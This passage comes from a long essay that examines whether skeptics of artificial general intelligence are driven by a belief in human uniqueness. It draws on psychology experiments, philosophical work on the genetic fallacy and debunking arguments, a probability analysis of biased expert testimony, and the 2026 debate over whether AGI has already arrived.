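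Mechanistic chauvinism, the other bias, means dismissing a working method because it isn't the one humans use. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general way to add that differs from the human way. A real example comes from an experiment they cite for a different purpose. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their version used 113 hours. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry. People don't add this way, but the method gave the right answers to sums that weren't in the network's training data.

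For part of its training, the same network already had the general method for addition, but answers it had memorized earlier interfered with that method and kept its test score down. Someone looking only at the score would have wrongly concluded that the network couldn't add.

The test, on this account, is whether the method is general. By that standard Block was not being chauvinistic about his lookup table, since the table cannot respond to a conversation that its makers left out. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition are a harder case. Jennifer Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' judgments about which sentences are grammatical match people's, but these linguists deny that the models really know any grammar, because the models are statistical systems that predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf answer that the models seem to represent the nested structure of sentences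 internally. Insisting that knowing grammar requires the specific machinery that linguists attribute to humans would settle the question by definition.

They say the same about requiring a biological substrate. If an ability has to run on neurons to count, no experiment could show that a computer has it. This is right about abilities, but it doesn't affect Searle's argument, which assumes the Chinese room gives perfect answers. Neither bias affects Lucas's argument, because it isn't about test results.

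### Seeing people where there are none

The opposite mistake is to credit machines with human traits they don't have. In 1880 Butler wrote that kittens make this kind of mistake when they see the end of a shoelace jump about and think it is alive, and that a toy mouse that seemed to wash its face with its paws would at first fool us too. Weizenbaum's secretary made a similar mistake when she asked to be alone with his program.

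Wolfe Mays saw this danger in his reply to Turing, another paper called *Can machines think* (1952). If a machine talked about its feelings, he said, we might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside. That suspicion was sensible in 1952, and it is why Turing's oral exam matters, since a record can't answer a question that nobody foresaw. But Mays also relied on the fact that people usually reserve the word "thinking" for human beings. This is a fact about English usage, which Turing had predicted would change by the end of the century.

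One can try to avoid both mistakes by describing AI systems without human terms. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that calling an AI system stupid is as anthropomorphic as calling it intelligent, because such systems "do not think; they compute". This slogan assumes that computing is never thinking, which is the question in dispute.

Millière and Rathkopf prefer to look inside the models, though they warn that this can mislead in both directions. A researcher may find a circuit that performs a task in an unfamiliar way, as Nanda did. She may also find a pattern that looks like a human concept but has hardly any effect on what the model does. She can tell these cases apart by altering what she found and checking whether the model's answers change.

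## Whether skeptics are in fact defending human uniqueness

The charge of exceptionalism concerns what particular skeptics believe, and many have stated their beliefs in print. Some say that humans are unique. Others call themselves materialists, and several contrast machines with all living things, not only with humans.

### Skeptics who say that humans are special

The clearest case is William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of design by an intelligent agent. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he argues that people who look forward to AGI are worshipping something of their own making. By AGI he means a machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability, which is more than the ordinary definition requires. He says that humans are "clearly the greater"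 in relation to their technology, and that AGI would reverse this natural order.

Some of Dembski's reasoning is theological, although he describes his work as "not a religious essay" and promises a philosophical and scientific case that the mind is not a mechanical device. He argues that because AGI can never be God's equal, it can never equal "the creatures made in God's image" either. That doesn't follow, since a machine could fall far short of God and still do chemistry better than any human. The inference works only for someone who already believes that being made in God's image puts humans beyond anything they could build, which is the belief that critics suspect skeptics of holding.

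He also points out that Blaise Pascal's 17th-century calculating machine may have beaten him at some arithmetic, yet nobody would say it exceeded him "in its very order of being". This is true, but a being's rank doesn't show what it can do.

Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorem. In *Why the Human Mind Cannot Be Reduced to A Mathematical System*, published on the site Mind Matters, he uses the arguments of Lucas and Penrose to conclude that the mind has a "transcendent ability to perceive mathematical truth" and that a mind controls the world. The charge of human exceptionalism is accurate here, and the site's appeal for donations refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

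A religious publisher doesn't always mean a religious argument, though. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, an article in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, compares AI to the world's best dribbler of a basketball, who can't shoot, pass or defend. He grants that an AI recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for almost a century, but says this is a "thin slice" of intelligence. An atheist could make the same comparison. Whether it is apt depends on how broad AI's abilities are, which anyone can test. (Sammons sets the bar high, since his AGI would equal the smartest human in every field.)

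### Skeptics who don't

Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as "a version of strict materialism". They complain that the reply from physics treats them as if they thought intelligence involved something non-physical, and they write, "we never make this suggestion".

Materialism alone doesn't clear the skeptics of human exceptionalism, because a materialist could still think that evolution gave only humans something no machine could have. The scope of their argument is better evidence that they aren't defending human uniqueness. They apply it to crows as well as people. They say the mind is beyond the reach of software because it is a complex system, and they also count some inanimate things in nature as complex systems.

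The charge of human exceptionalism is even harder to apply to van Rooij and colleagues, since they accept that thinking may be a form of computation. Their proof doesn't use any fact about people. Every step would still hold if crow behavior replaced human behavior, which is part of Guerzhoy's objection to it. Van Rooij and colleagues do worry about how AI affects the way people see themselves, but someone could share that worry and reject the proof, or accept the proof without sharing the worry.

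Penrose is easy to mistake for a defender of human uniqueness because writers like Holloway borrow his argument. Holloway says Penrose has shown that the physical world needs a mind's transcendent power to operate. Penrose himself looks for an uncomputable physical process in microtubules, which yeast cells also have, so his theory is a poor basis for claiming that humans are unique. His view even allows for an artificial mind, if engineers could build a device that used the same process. Penrose and Holloway start from much the same reading of Gödel's theorem, but Penrose arrives at a new physics and Holloway at a world run by a mind, so the argument evidently doesn't require either worldview.

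### Defending people without limiting machines

Some writers who sound like skeptics are defending human values and make no claim about what computers could ever do. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recounts raising the objection with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked how solving problems faster could make a system superhuman if it can't reflect on itself, feel for others or tell right from wrong. She believes that calling such systems superhuman devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human.

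Vallor's claims are about today's AI systems, which she says are not conscious, and about the words people use to describe them. She says the most ordinary human "does vastly more than the most powerful AI system". This is plausible only if what a human does includes loving and grieving as well as solving problems, and she thinks it should. Someone who expected AGI next year could agree with all of this.

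"Digital humanism" covers a wider range of views. It names a movement whose 2019 Vienna manifesto asks that people shape technology to fit human values, and a computer scientist who expects AGI could sign it. It is also the title of a book by the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, which goes further. Nida-Rümelin holds that people author their own actions because they weigh reasons, and that software only simulates this. He also appeals to the undecidability results of the 1930s to argue that reasoning is not an algorithm. He therefore shares part of his position with Vallor and part with Lucas. His argument separates reasoners from computers, so it would group an alien that weighed reasons with humans.

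### Where the arguments draw the line

One can test the other skeptics' arguments the same way, by asking what each one excludes and what besides a human being could still meet its criteria.

| Skeptic | What the argument excludes | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Turing machines | an artifact that isn't a Turing machine |
| Penrose | anything that only computes | anything that uses the right uncomputable process |
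| Landgrebe and Smith | software | crows |
| Roli and colleagues | algorithms | other organisms |
| Searle (on understanding) | programs, by themselves | Martians, and machines with the brain's causal powers |
| Seth (on consciousness) | probably anything that isn't alive | other animals |
| Dembski | anything that people build | perhaps aliens |

Only Dembski's case depends on a special status for humans, and even he doesn't rule out superior aliens. He calls their arrival an intriguing possibility for which there is no evidence.

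Roli and colleagues draw the line between living and nonliving things, and so, more tentatively, does Seth. That puts crows on the same side as humans, so pride in the human species does not explain their position well. Critics could accuse them of favoring living things, but that is a different charge and would need its own evidence.

A critic could answer that the wider line is a pretext, and that skeptics start from a wish to keep humans special and then look for a respectable principle that excludes computers. Reading their arguments can't rule this out, because the suspicion is about why they found the principle convincing. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people in general reason this way.

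### Does news about AI change what people value in humans?

Many people believe that human minds are unique, as Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) report in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. It is harder to tell whether people adjust their other beliefs to protect this one.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) listed 20 traits, classing ten, such as using logic and language, as shared with AI and the other ten, such as humor, morality and love, as distinctively human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment. About 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings but, to the researchers' surprise,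 didn't rate logic or language any lower.

Participants were judging what makes someone human, not what a machine can do, so this is not clear evidence of moving the goalposts. A person can decide that love matters more than logic and still think computers are excellent at logic.

Psychologists in Beijing found nearly the opposite pattern. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT have a remarkable capacity for thought and action, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have very little, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans):

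| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots are very capable | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots are not very capable | 5.20 |

The first group averaged 0.46 standard deviations below the second and 0.59 below the third, which are medium-sized effects. With a gap of half a standard deviation, about three in ten people in the lower group still score above the higher group's average.

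In the second experiment, the feeling that machines were blurring the boundary with humans accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. When the researchers induced that feeling directly in the third experiment, the ratings fell by just 0.21 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The rating scale also allows an explanation that doesn't involve feeling threatened, since someone who has just read that robots plan well may rate planning as more essential *for robots*.

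Santoro and Monin's participants placed more value on traits that machines lack, while participants in Beijing placed less value on traits that machines have and did not change how they valued feelings and desires. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different traits and comparison groups, and they may be right. But both teams explain their results by a need to feel distinct. Since that theory could explain either pattern, each result supports it only modestly.

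People may also revise their standards for good reasons. The computer Deep Blue played world-class chess by evaluating some 200 million positions a second, so it was sensible to conclude that chess does not require general intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes this point about tests of AI. Researchers tend to replace a test once a machine passes it, and the new test may just reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

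### Do people deny machines a mind because they aren't human?

The largest effects come from experiments on imaginary robots. In one experiment from *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), 201 people saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a health store. Half were told she was a robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", able to do everything human employees do. Participants rated her on intangible qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, using a scale from 0 to 10. The human scored 7.01 and the robot 1.72, a gap of 2.17 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

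De Freitas and colleagues call this speciesism, by analogy with prejudice against animals, and say that people deny robots these qualities "as it suits them". The experiment doesn't establish that. Participants knew that the robot behaved like a person, but Searle and his critics have argued for decades about whether behavior is enough for consciousness. Someone who gave the robot a low score may have agreed with Searle that it isn't.

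The comparison included no animal or alien, so it also can't separate a preference for humans from a preference for living things. Not seeing the robot as a "living organism" or "biological being" predicted the low scores. If anything, this suggests that ordinary people draw the line where Seth does, between living and nonliving things.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing motive. When the researchers described the robots as workers in dangerous conditions, participants were less willing to say that the robots could understand being harmed. People similarly think less of the mental capacities of animals they eat. Self-interest does seem to shape beliefs about minds here, but the interest is in using robots with a clear conscience, not in being special.

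The same researchers also found that these beliefs can change considerably. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, and had them write down why the argument was likely to be true. Belief in the possibility of conscious robots averaged 6.36 out of 10 among those who heard that robots could be conscious and 3.02 among those who heard that they couldn't. The first group saw robots as more of a threat to human distinctiveness, yet was more comfortable with robots working in shops and restaurants. If a threat to human uniqueness reliably made people reject machines, one would expect the first group to be less comfortable.

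### Does the belief distort judgments of ability?

The studies most relevant to the charge against skeptics are those in which people judge a machine's work. The best design shows everyone the same work and changes only whether it is labeled as made by a human or by AI. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four such experiments on art, with 1,708 participants. People liked a work less and found it less creative when they believed that AI had made it. The effect was stronger among those who considered creativity uniquely human. Since the work was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. But people often value art partly for who made it and why, and they have much less reason to care who produced a proof or a diagnosis.

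A study of reasoning comes nearer to the point but has a weaker design. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave people two unlabeled texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a human, and asked them to rate the logic. At least nine in ten guessed correctly which was the AI's. One group had received instruction in logical reasoning and another had not:

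| Group | AI's text | Human's text |
|---|---|---|
| With instruction | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Without instruction | 3.56 | 4.20 |

The researchers conclude that people's existing views of AI influence their ratings. That may be right, but the study used only one human text and one AI text, and the human text may have been better. The AI had invented the studies it cited, yet participants who preferred its text praised the evidence. If bias did affect the ratings, it could evidently help the AI as well as hurt it. Instruction halved the gap between the two texts' ratings, mostly because participants who had received it rated the human text lower.

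Religious belief also seems to matter. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes toward AI in two surveys, one of 1,021 people in Chile and one of 411 religious people in the United States. But the surveys measured anxiety and a sense of threat, and a person may fear AI because she thinks it will be very capable. AI can also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and reading about AI weakened religious conviction.

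Many people seem to give up some of their belief in human uniqueness as they get used to AI. *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, a survey of 487 American teenagers by Pan, Xu and Ward, found that those who used AI more saw a smaller gap between humans and AI, both in acting on purpose and in feeling. They thought as highly of humans as the others did, but more highly of AI. The survey can't show whether using AI changed their minds or whether teenagers who already thought well of AI used it more. PsyPost describes research on the possibility that people who meet machines with humanlike emotions start to see other people as less human.

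### From the public to the skeptics

These experiments make it likely that some skeptics are drawn to the idea that humans are unique, since many people are. They don't show that this attraction explains anyone's argument. Participants quickly rated traits, shop assistants and pictures, and weren't asked to check a proof. The effects are also averages, and most are small enough that many individuals don't fit them.

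The wish for humans to be superior is also a poor explanation of why specialists disagree, because nearly everyone shares it. Even Turing, an optimist about machine intelligence, admitted to feeling it. A critic who uses it to explain why Landgrebe rejects AGI and Rapaport doesn't would have to show that Landgrebe feels it more strongly or is worse at resisting it.

Training might make specialists better at keeping their beliefs from biasing their reasoning, as instruction in logic perhaps did for the readers in Cun's study. It might also make them better at finding arguments for what they already believe. Psychologists could test this directly by giving logicians a flawed proof that no machine can match human thought and an equally flawed proof on a neutral subject. They could then see whether the logicians who believe most strongly in human uniqueness miss more of the errors in the first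 proof. None of these experiments did anything similar.

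## Whether a skeptic's motive counts against the argument

A skeptic might admit that he looked for a proof that no machine can match humans because he has always wanted humans to be special. This admission gives readers a new reason to doubt his conclusion if they were only taking his word for it, but not if they have checked the proof, since its steps haven't changed.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

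The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it, without examining the case for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study told her she would lose the election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as taking it bravely, at the cost of campaign donations, wouldn't make it right. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither depends on who is making it.

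In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong, without showing it, and explains how he came to be so silly. Lewis named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said that because he was a man. A reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's summary: "Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons".

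Lewis's remedy was to check whether a belief is wrong before asking why someone holds it. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, someone has to go through his accounts to find out whether he is right, because studying his wishes can't settle it. If the arithmetic turns out to be wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake.

Replying "You only say that because you want humans to be special" is Bulverism if it takes the place of checking the argument. The best objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that AGI doesn't require a model that predicts the brain, and a critic can make it without knowing anything about either of them.

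### Debunking arguments

Sometimes the origin of a belief does matter. If someone decided what to believe by tossing a coin, her belief would be unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. An argument of this type is called a debunking argument, and Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form. Applied to a skeptic, it runs:

1. She believes that AGI is impossible because she wants humans to be special.
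2. Wanting something to be true is not a way of finding out whether it is.
3. So her belief is unjustified.

Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, says that arguments like this are generally valid in form, and that their soundness depends on the causal story behind them. Here premise 1 gives the causal story, and it is a strong claim, because the wish debunks the belief only if it leaves no room for good reasons. It isn't enough that the wish played some part. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity.

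Kahane also discusses a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the ideas, it may have led him to look for good reasons for them, and he may have kept believing them because of those reasons. A skeptic could likewise start from a wish and end with a justified belief. Her belief would not be justified if her arguments looked good to her only because of the wish, but the evidence about skeptics' actual motives is far from establishing that.

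Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Klement explains that wishful thinking is unreliable but not "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Proving that every skeptic was biased would therefore provide no evidence that AGI is possible.

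Debunking works best against beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because there are no other reasons to examine. Searle relies on such an intuition when he says that a computer made of water pipes would obviously understand nothing. A critic might trace this intuition to long experience with simple machines, as Turing did with similar opinions. But people also see minds where there are none, so a skeptic can cast the same doubt on the intuition that a fluent chatbot understands.

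### Objections to debunking

Philosophers have made debunking arguments against beliefs about morality, mathematics, color and many other subjects. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) surveys the main replies. One is that a single fact may explain both a belief and its truth. For example, feeding children helps them survive, which may explain both why evolution led people to think it good and why it is good. A skeptic could similarly say that if humans do have a power that no machine can have, that power may be what makes them feel special. A critic can dismiss this reply only by arguing that humans have no such power, which is the original point in dispute.

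Other replies concern circularity. People often defend their moral beliefs by appealing to other moral beliefs, and debunkers object that this assumes what is in question. The defenders answer that nobody can check all her beliefs without relying on some of them. A skeptic would need this answer if her only evidence that humans are special were her own strong sense that they are, but not if she had a proof.

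Some debunkers rely on the principle that people should suspend a belief if they think the fact believed plays no part in explaining why they believe it. Korman describes two objections. The principle may refute itself, because it is abstract and doesn't seem to explain why anyone believes it. It also seems to rule out beliefs about the future, since tomorrow's sunrise does not cause today's belief in it, and the arrival of AGI, if it happens, does not cause today's forecasts. One can weaken the principle to allow a common explanation, such as the laws of nature behind both the sunrise and the belief, but this also allows the reply that a single fact explains both the belief and the fact believed.

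The charge against skeptics doesn't need the strong principle, since everyone agrees that wishful thinking is unreliable. Its problems are that premise 1 is hard to establish and that the conclusion is very limited.

### Checking a proof

Once someone has checked a proof, its author's motives don't affect whether it is valid. The gap Guerzhoy found in van Rooij and colleagues' proof would be there whatever they hoped to prove. The same is true of proofs that make AI look good. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in announcing that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the programs that verified the proof checked only its steps.

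Before anyone has checked a proof, its author's motive affects how far to trust it. Klement imagines a mathematician who has just proved something surprising and reassures himself that he rarely makes mistakes. If he wrote the proof under great stress or pressure to publish, he has less reason to feel reassured, though neither affects whether the proof is valid. A strong wish for the result to be true is a similar reason to check again. It helps if the checker would like the proof to fail.

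Lucas's argument relies on Gödel's theorem, which is proven, but also on a disputed premise that the theorem doesn't establish, namely that people can see that the relevant Gödel sentence is true. A skeptic's wishes may affect how plausible she finds that premise, even though they have no bearing on the proof.

### Weighing evidence

Landgrebe and Smith believe that nobody will ever find the mathematics needed to model a brain. This is a judgment about evidence, and motive can affect such judgments without the person noticing. Worsnip explains in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that people can't usually believe something just because they want to, but they seek out welcome evidence, give it too much weight, or misjudge which side it supports. A person who wants AGI to be impossible might read every report of a chatbot's failure, skip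 the successes, and sincerely conclude that the evidence supports her view.

Worsnip gives the example of a billionaire who becomes convinced that taxing income is theft. The billionaire may have sophisticated arguments, but the belief suits him suspiciously well. Worsnip argues as follows:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence of motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
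3. Anyone who gets evidence that her belief is irrational should become less confident in it.
4. So anyone with a suspiciously convenient belief should become less confident in it.

The main dispute is over premise 3. Some philosophers say that only the original evidence counts, and that one should keep a belief if that evidence supports it. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person whose upbringing led her to a well-supported belief could count herself lucky.

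*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) tests this reply with a thought experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw hidden cues that made them misread the data, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably answer, "The data are compelling, so luckily I was in the other half", because that answer relies on her reading of the data, which is in doubt. She needs an independent reason to trust that reading. An experimenter could also have been exposed to hidden cues, as anyone could, but has no evidence that she was.

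The charge of exceptionalism usually shows only that a skeptic might be biased, since nearly everyone would like humans to be special. It would be stronger evidence of bias if a skeptic gave up one argument after another without becoming less certain of the conclusion. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origin is a reason to worry about the belief but not to give it up.

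Worsnip also objects to the rule that critics should discuss only the arguments. Biased people will always judge their own arguments good, and it is often impossible to prove that someone has given a piece of evidence slightly too much weight. He is right, but his alternative is also easy to abuse. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns that people can use what they know about biases to attack anything they dislike. People also tend to think they are less biased than others. A reader who can see the evidence herself can use her suspicion to look for what a skeptic may have left out, and then weigh the evidence again.

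### Taking an expert's word

Most people can't check a reduction from one computational problem to another, so they have to rely on experts. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses when a suspicion of bias is a good reason to discount what someone says. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a contest for young musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father, so you can reasonably discount his opinion. Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge specially trained to avoid this kind of bias, the family relationship alone is no longer enough reason to discount his opinion.

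A fair charge of bias therefore needs evidence that something tends to distort judgments of this kind and that it applies to this person. The critic must also know of nothing that offsets it. Disagreement is not enough, because if critics could assume they were right and infer that a clever, well-informed opponent must be biased, anyone could dismiss any opponent this way. Ballantyne concludes that we have good grounds for such charges less often than we might like.

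A calculation shows how much a motive matters. Suppose you start out thinking AGI is as likely to be possible as impossible. An expert says "impossible" 80% of the time if it is impossible and 20% of the time if it isn't. Out of 100 cases, AGI is impossible in 50, and the expert says so in 40 of them. He also says so in 10 of the other 50. He is therefore right in 40 of the 50 cases where he says it, so hearing him raises the probability that AGI is impossible from 50% to 80%.

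Now suppose that half of such experts would say "impossible" regardless of the evidence. As a group, the experts would then say "impossible" in 90% of the cases where it is true and 60% of the cases where it is false. With 50 cases of each kind, they would say it correctly 45 times and wrongly 30 times, so a verdict of "impossible" would be right only 60% of the time.

| Experts who would say it regardless | Say "impossible" if it is | Say "impossible" if it isn't | Probability after hearing it |
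|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The probability never falls below 50%, so a biased expert's word is at worst no evidence either way, and never evidence for the opposite view. Saying "possible" is still as strong a piece of evidence as it would be without the bias, because the biased experts never say it. In the second row, where half the experts are biased, experts say "possible" 40% of the time if AGI is possible and 10% of the time if it isn't, so hearing it raises the probability that AGI is possible to 80%.

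If the expert supplies a proof, and others check both its steps and its premises, the proof is equally good whichever row of the table the expert is in.

The percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows that to discount a skeptic's word, a critic needs some idea of how common the bias is among such experts, not just an explanation of why it might exist.

### The motives of those who expect AGI

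People who expect AGI have possible motives too. Some work for AI companies or own shares in them, and gain if investors believe AGI is coming. A forecaster may enjoy the status of having predicted it first. Others hope that AGI will free people from human limits, including disease and perhaps death. Dembski's complaint that such people worship an idol targets their motives, just as the charge of exceptionalism targets the skeptics' motives. Either is a genetic fallacy if it replaces an answer to the other side's arguments.

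An AI company researcher's word should be given less weight for the same reason as a motivated skeptic's. If half of a company's researchers would say "AGI is possible" whatever the evidence, hearing one of them say it raises the probability from 50% to only 60%, rather than to the 80% it would reach if they all followed the evidence.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) defends people who expect machines far more capable than any human within a few years. He is skeptical of that forecast, but says it would be wrong to dismiss these people as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company deceived its investors. Many of the people he defends don't work for AI companies, and those who do have built something that works.

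He also cites their record. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven skill gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about the next five years of AI has held up surprisingly well.

A forecasting record is better evidence than a guess about motives because it shows how often someone is right, whatever their biases. A forecaster with shares in an AI company who is usually right deserves more trust than a disinterested one who is usually wrong. But one tournament question and one scenario are a small sample. They also concern what AI would do within a few years, so they are weak evidence on whether AGI is impossible in principle.

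Some people who expect AGI think it will be a catastrophe. Their belief is hard to attribute to wishful thinking, though a critic could still say that they want attention. A motive can be invented for almost any opinion about AGI, which is another reason to ask for evidence of one.

### When suspicion cancels out

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. Suppose you start at 50% and hear from one skeptic and one believer in AGI, and half of each group would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Their statements cancel out, so you stay at 50%. You would also stay there if neither were under suspicion, so suspicion makes no difference when the two sides are equal in number and equally biased.

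With three skeptics and one believer, equal suspicion of both sides leaves the majority ahead but makes its lead much weaker evidence. The believer cancels one skeptic, which leaves two. An unbiased expert multiplies the odds by 4 (80 divided by 20), so two make the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%. An expert from a half-biased group multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (90 divided by 60), so two make the odds 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. Both results assume that the experts reach their opinions independently.

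The philosopher Roger White argued that learning that people's opinions follow their backgrounds or interests gives no more reason for doubt than learning that they disagree. Worsnip replies that it does give more reason, because it makes motivated reasoning more likely on both sides. The calculation supports Worsnip, at least when one is relying on experts' word. A skeptic therefore can't recover her certainty by pointing out that AI companies are biased too, and both sides may need to become less certain.

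Suspicions about each side's motives cancel out only if both sides are equally biased. AI company employees may have more money at stake, while the wish for humans to be special is probably more widespread. It isn't clear which distorts expert opinion more.

### When the charge is fair

Lewis had no objection to explaining why someone made an error after the error has been found. Dembski's argument from God's image, for example, works only for people who already accept its conclusion, so a critic may fairly say that Dembski finds it convincing because of his beliefs about humanity. Dembski states those beliefs in his writing, so the critic doesn't have to guess at them.

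The charge is also fair when a skeptic holds machines to a standard that she doesn't apply to people. A reader can test for this by asking whether people meet the same requirement. Landgrebe and Smith object that a learning machine has no guarantee of success when the world differs from its training data, but people have no such guarantee either. Whiteley used the same test on Lucas when he wrote a sentence that Lucas could not consistently assert. A different standard is fine if there is a reason for it, and Tim Maudlin argued in 2026 that there are good reasons to treat machines differently.

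Believers in AGI can also judge machines and humans by different standards. Some count a model's right answers as proof of ability and blame its wrong answers on the questions, though they wouldn't mark a student's exam that way.

A double standard is a flaw in an argument whatever its cause, which may be a wish for humans to be special or just carelessness. A critic doesn't need to know the cause to ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people don't. That question is much easier for a skeptic to answer than "You only say that because you are human," because the skeptic can respond by giving a reason for the difference.

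## The 2026 dispute over whether AI has human-level intelligence

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, all at the University of California, San Diego, argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They say many objections hold machines to standards that people don't meet either. Most of their critics deny only that AGI has arrived, but a few, such as the philosopher Edward Feser, think no computer could ever be intelligent.

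### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from the usual definition of AGI and describe general intelligence in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They rely on clear cases rather than an exact threshold. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is far better at arithmetic.

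In a University of California article about their work, Johnson says a general intelligence can make mistakes, fail at some tasks, think unlike a human and lack superhuman ability.

Their method is the one people use on each other, as when Turing's examiner questions a student about a poem. If the student's answers are good, understanding explains them better than luck or memorization does. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues apply it to machines, using three levels of evidence:

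| Level | Evidence | Reached by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative work | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific discoveries | not claimed |

Johnson's evidence for the lowest level is a 2025 experiment in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without requiring them to win an olympiad medal. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 are good evidence for the third level too, at least in mathematics.

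They also reply to standard objections. To the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, they answer that people with false memories do too. They argue that intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. To the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

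The chess comparison works for a skill someone already has. But learning a new game from a short explanation is also a mental ability, and slow learners are worse at it. Chen and colleagues therefore need evidence that models can learn new tasks quickly. Some evidence exists, including Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences, in which a few worked examples were enough.

### Humans as the standard

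Chen and colleagues describe critics' claim that intelligence requires a body as "an anthropocentric bias that seems to be wielded only against AI". They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to them only by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesized voice, and this did not make him less intelligent.

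Several philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story found it puzzling to define AGI by what humans can do and then call it biased to expect machines to do some of those things. Controlling one's movements is arguably one of those abilities. By that definition, he said, the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still not have AGI.

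Story has found a small gap in the definition. The definition requires only the ability to do *almost* all cognitive tasks, and Hawking was intelligent even though he couldn't tie a shoelace. Chen and colleagues could also say that moving one's muscles isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain which tasks are.

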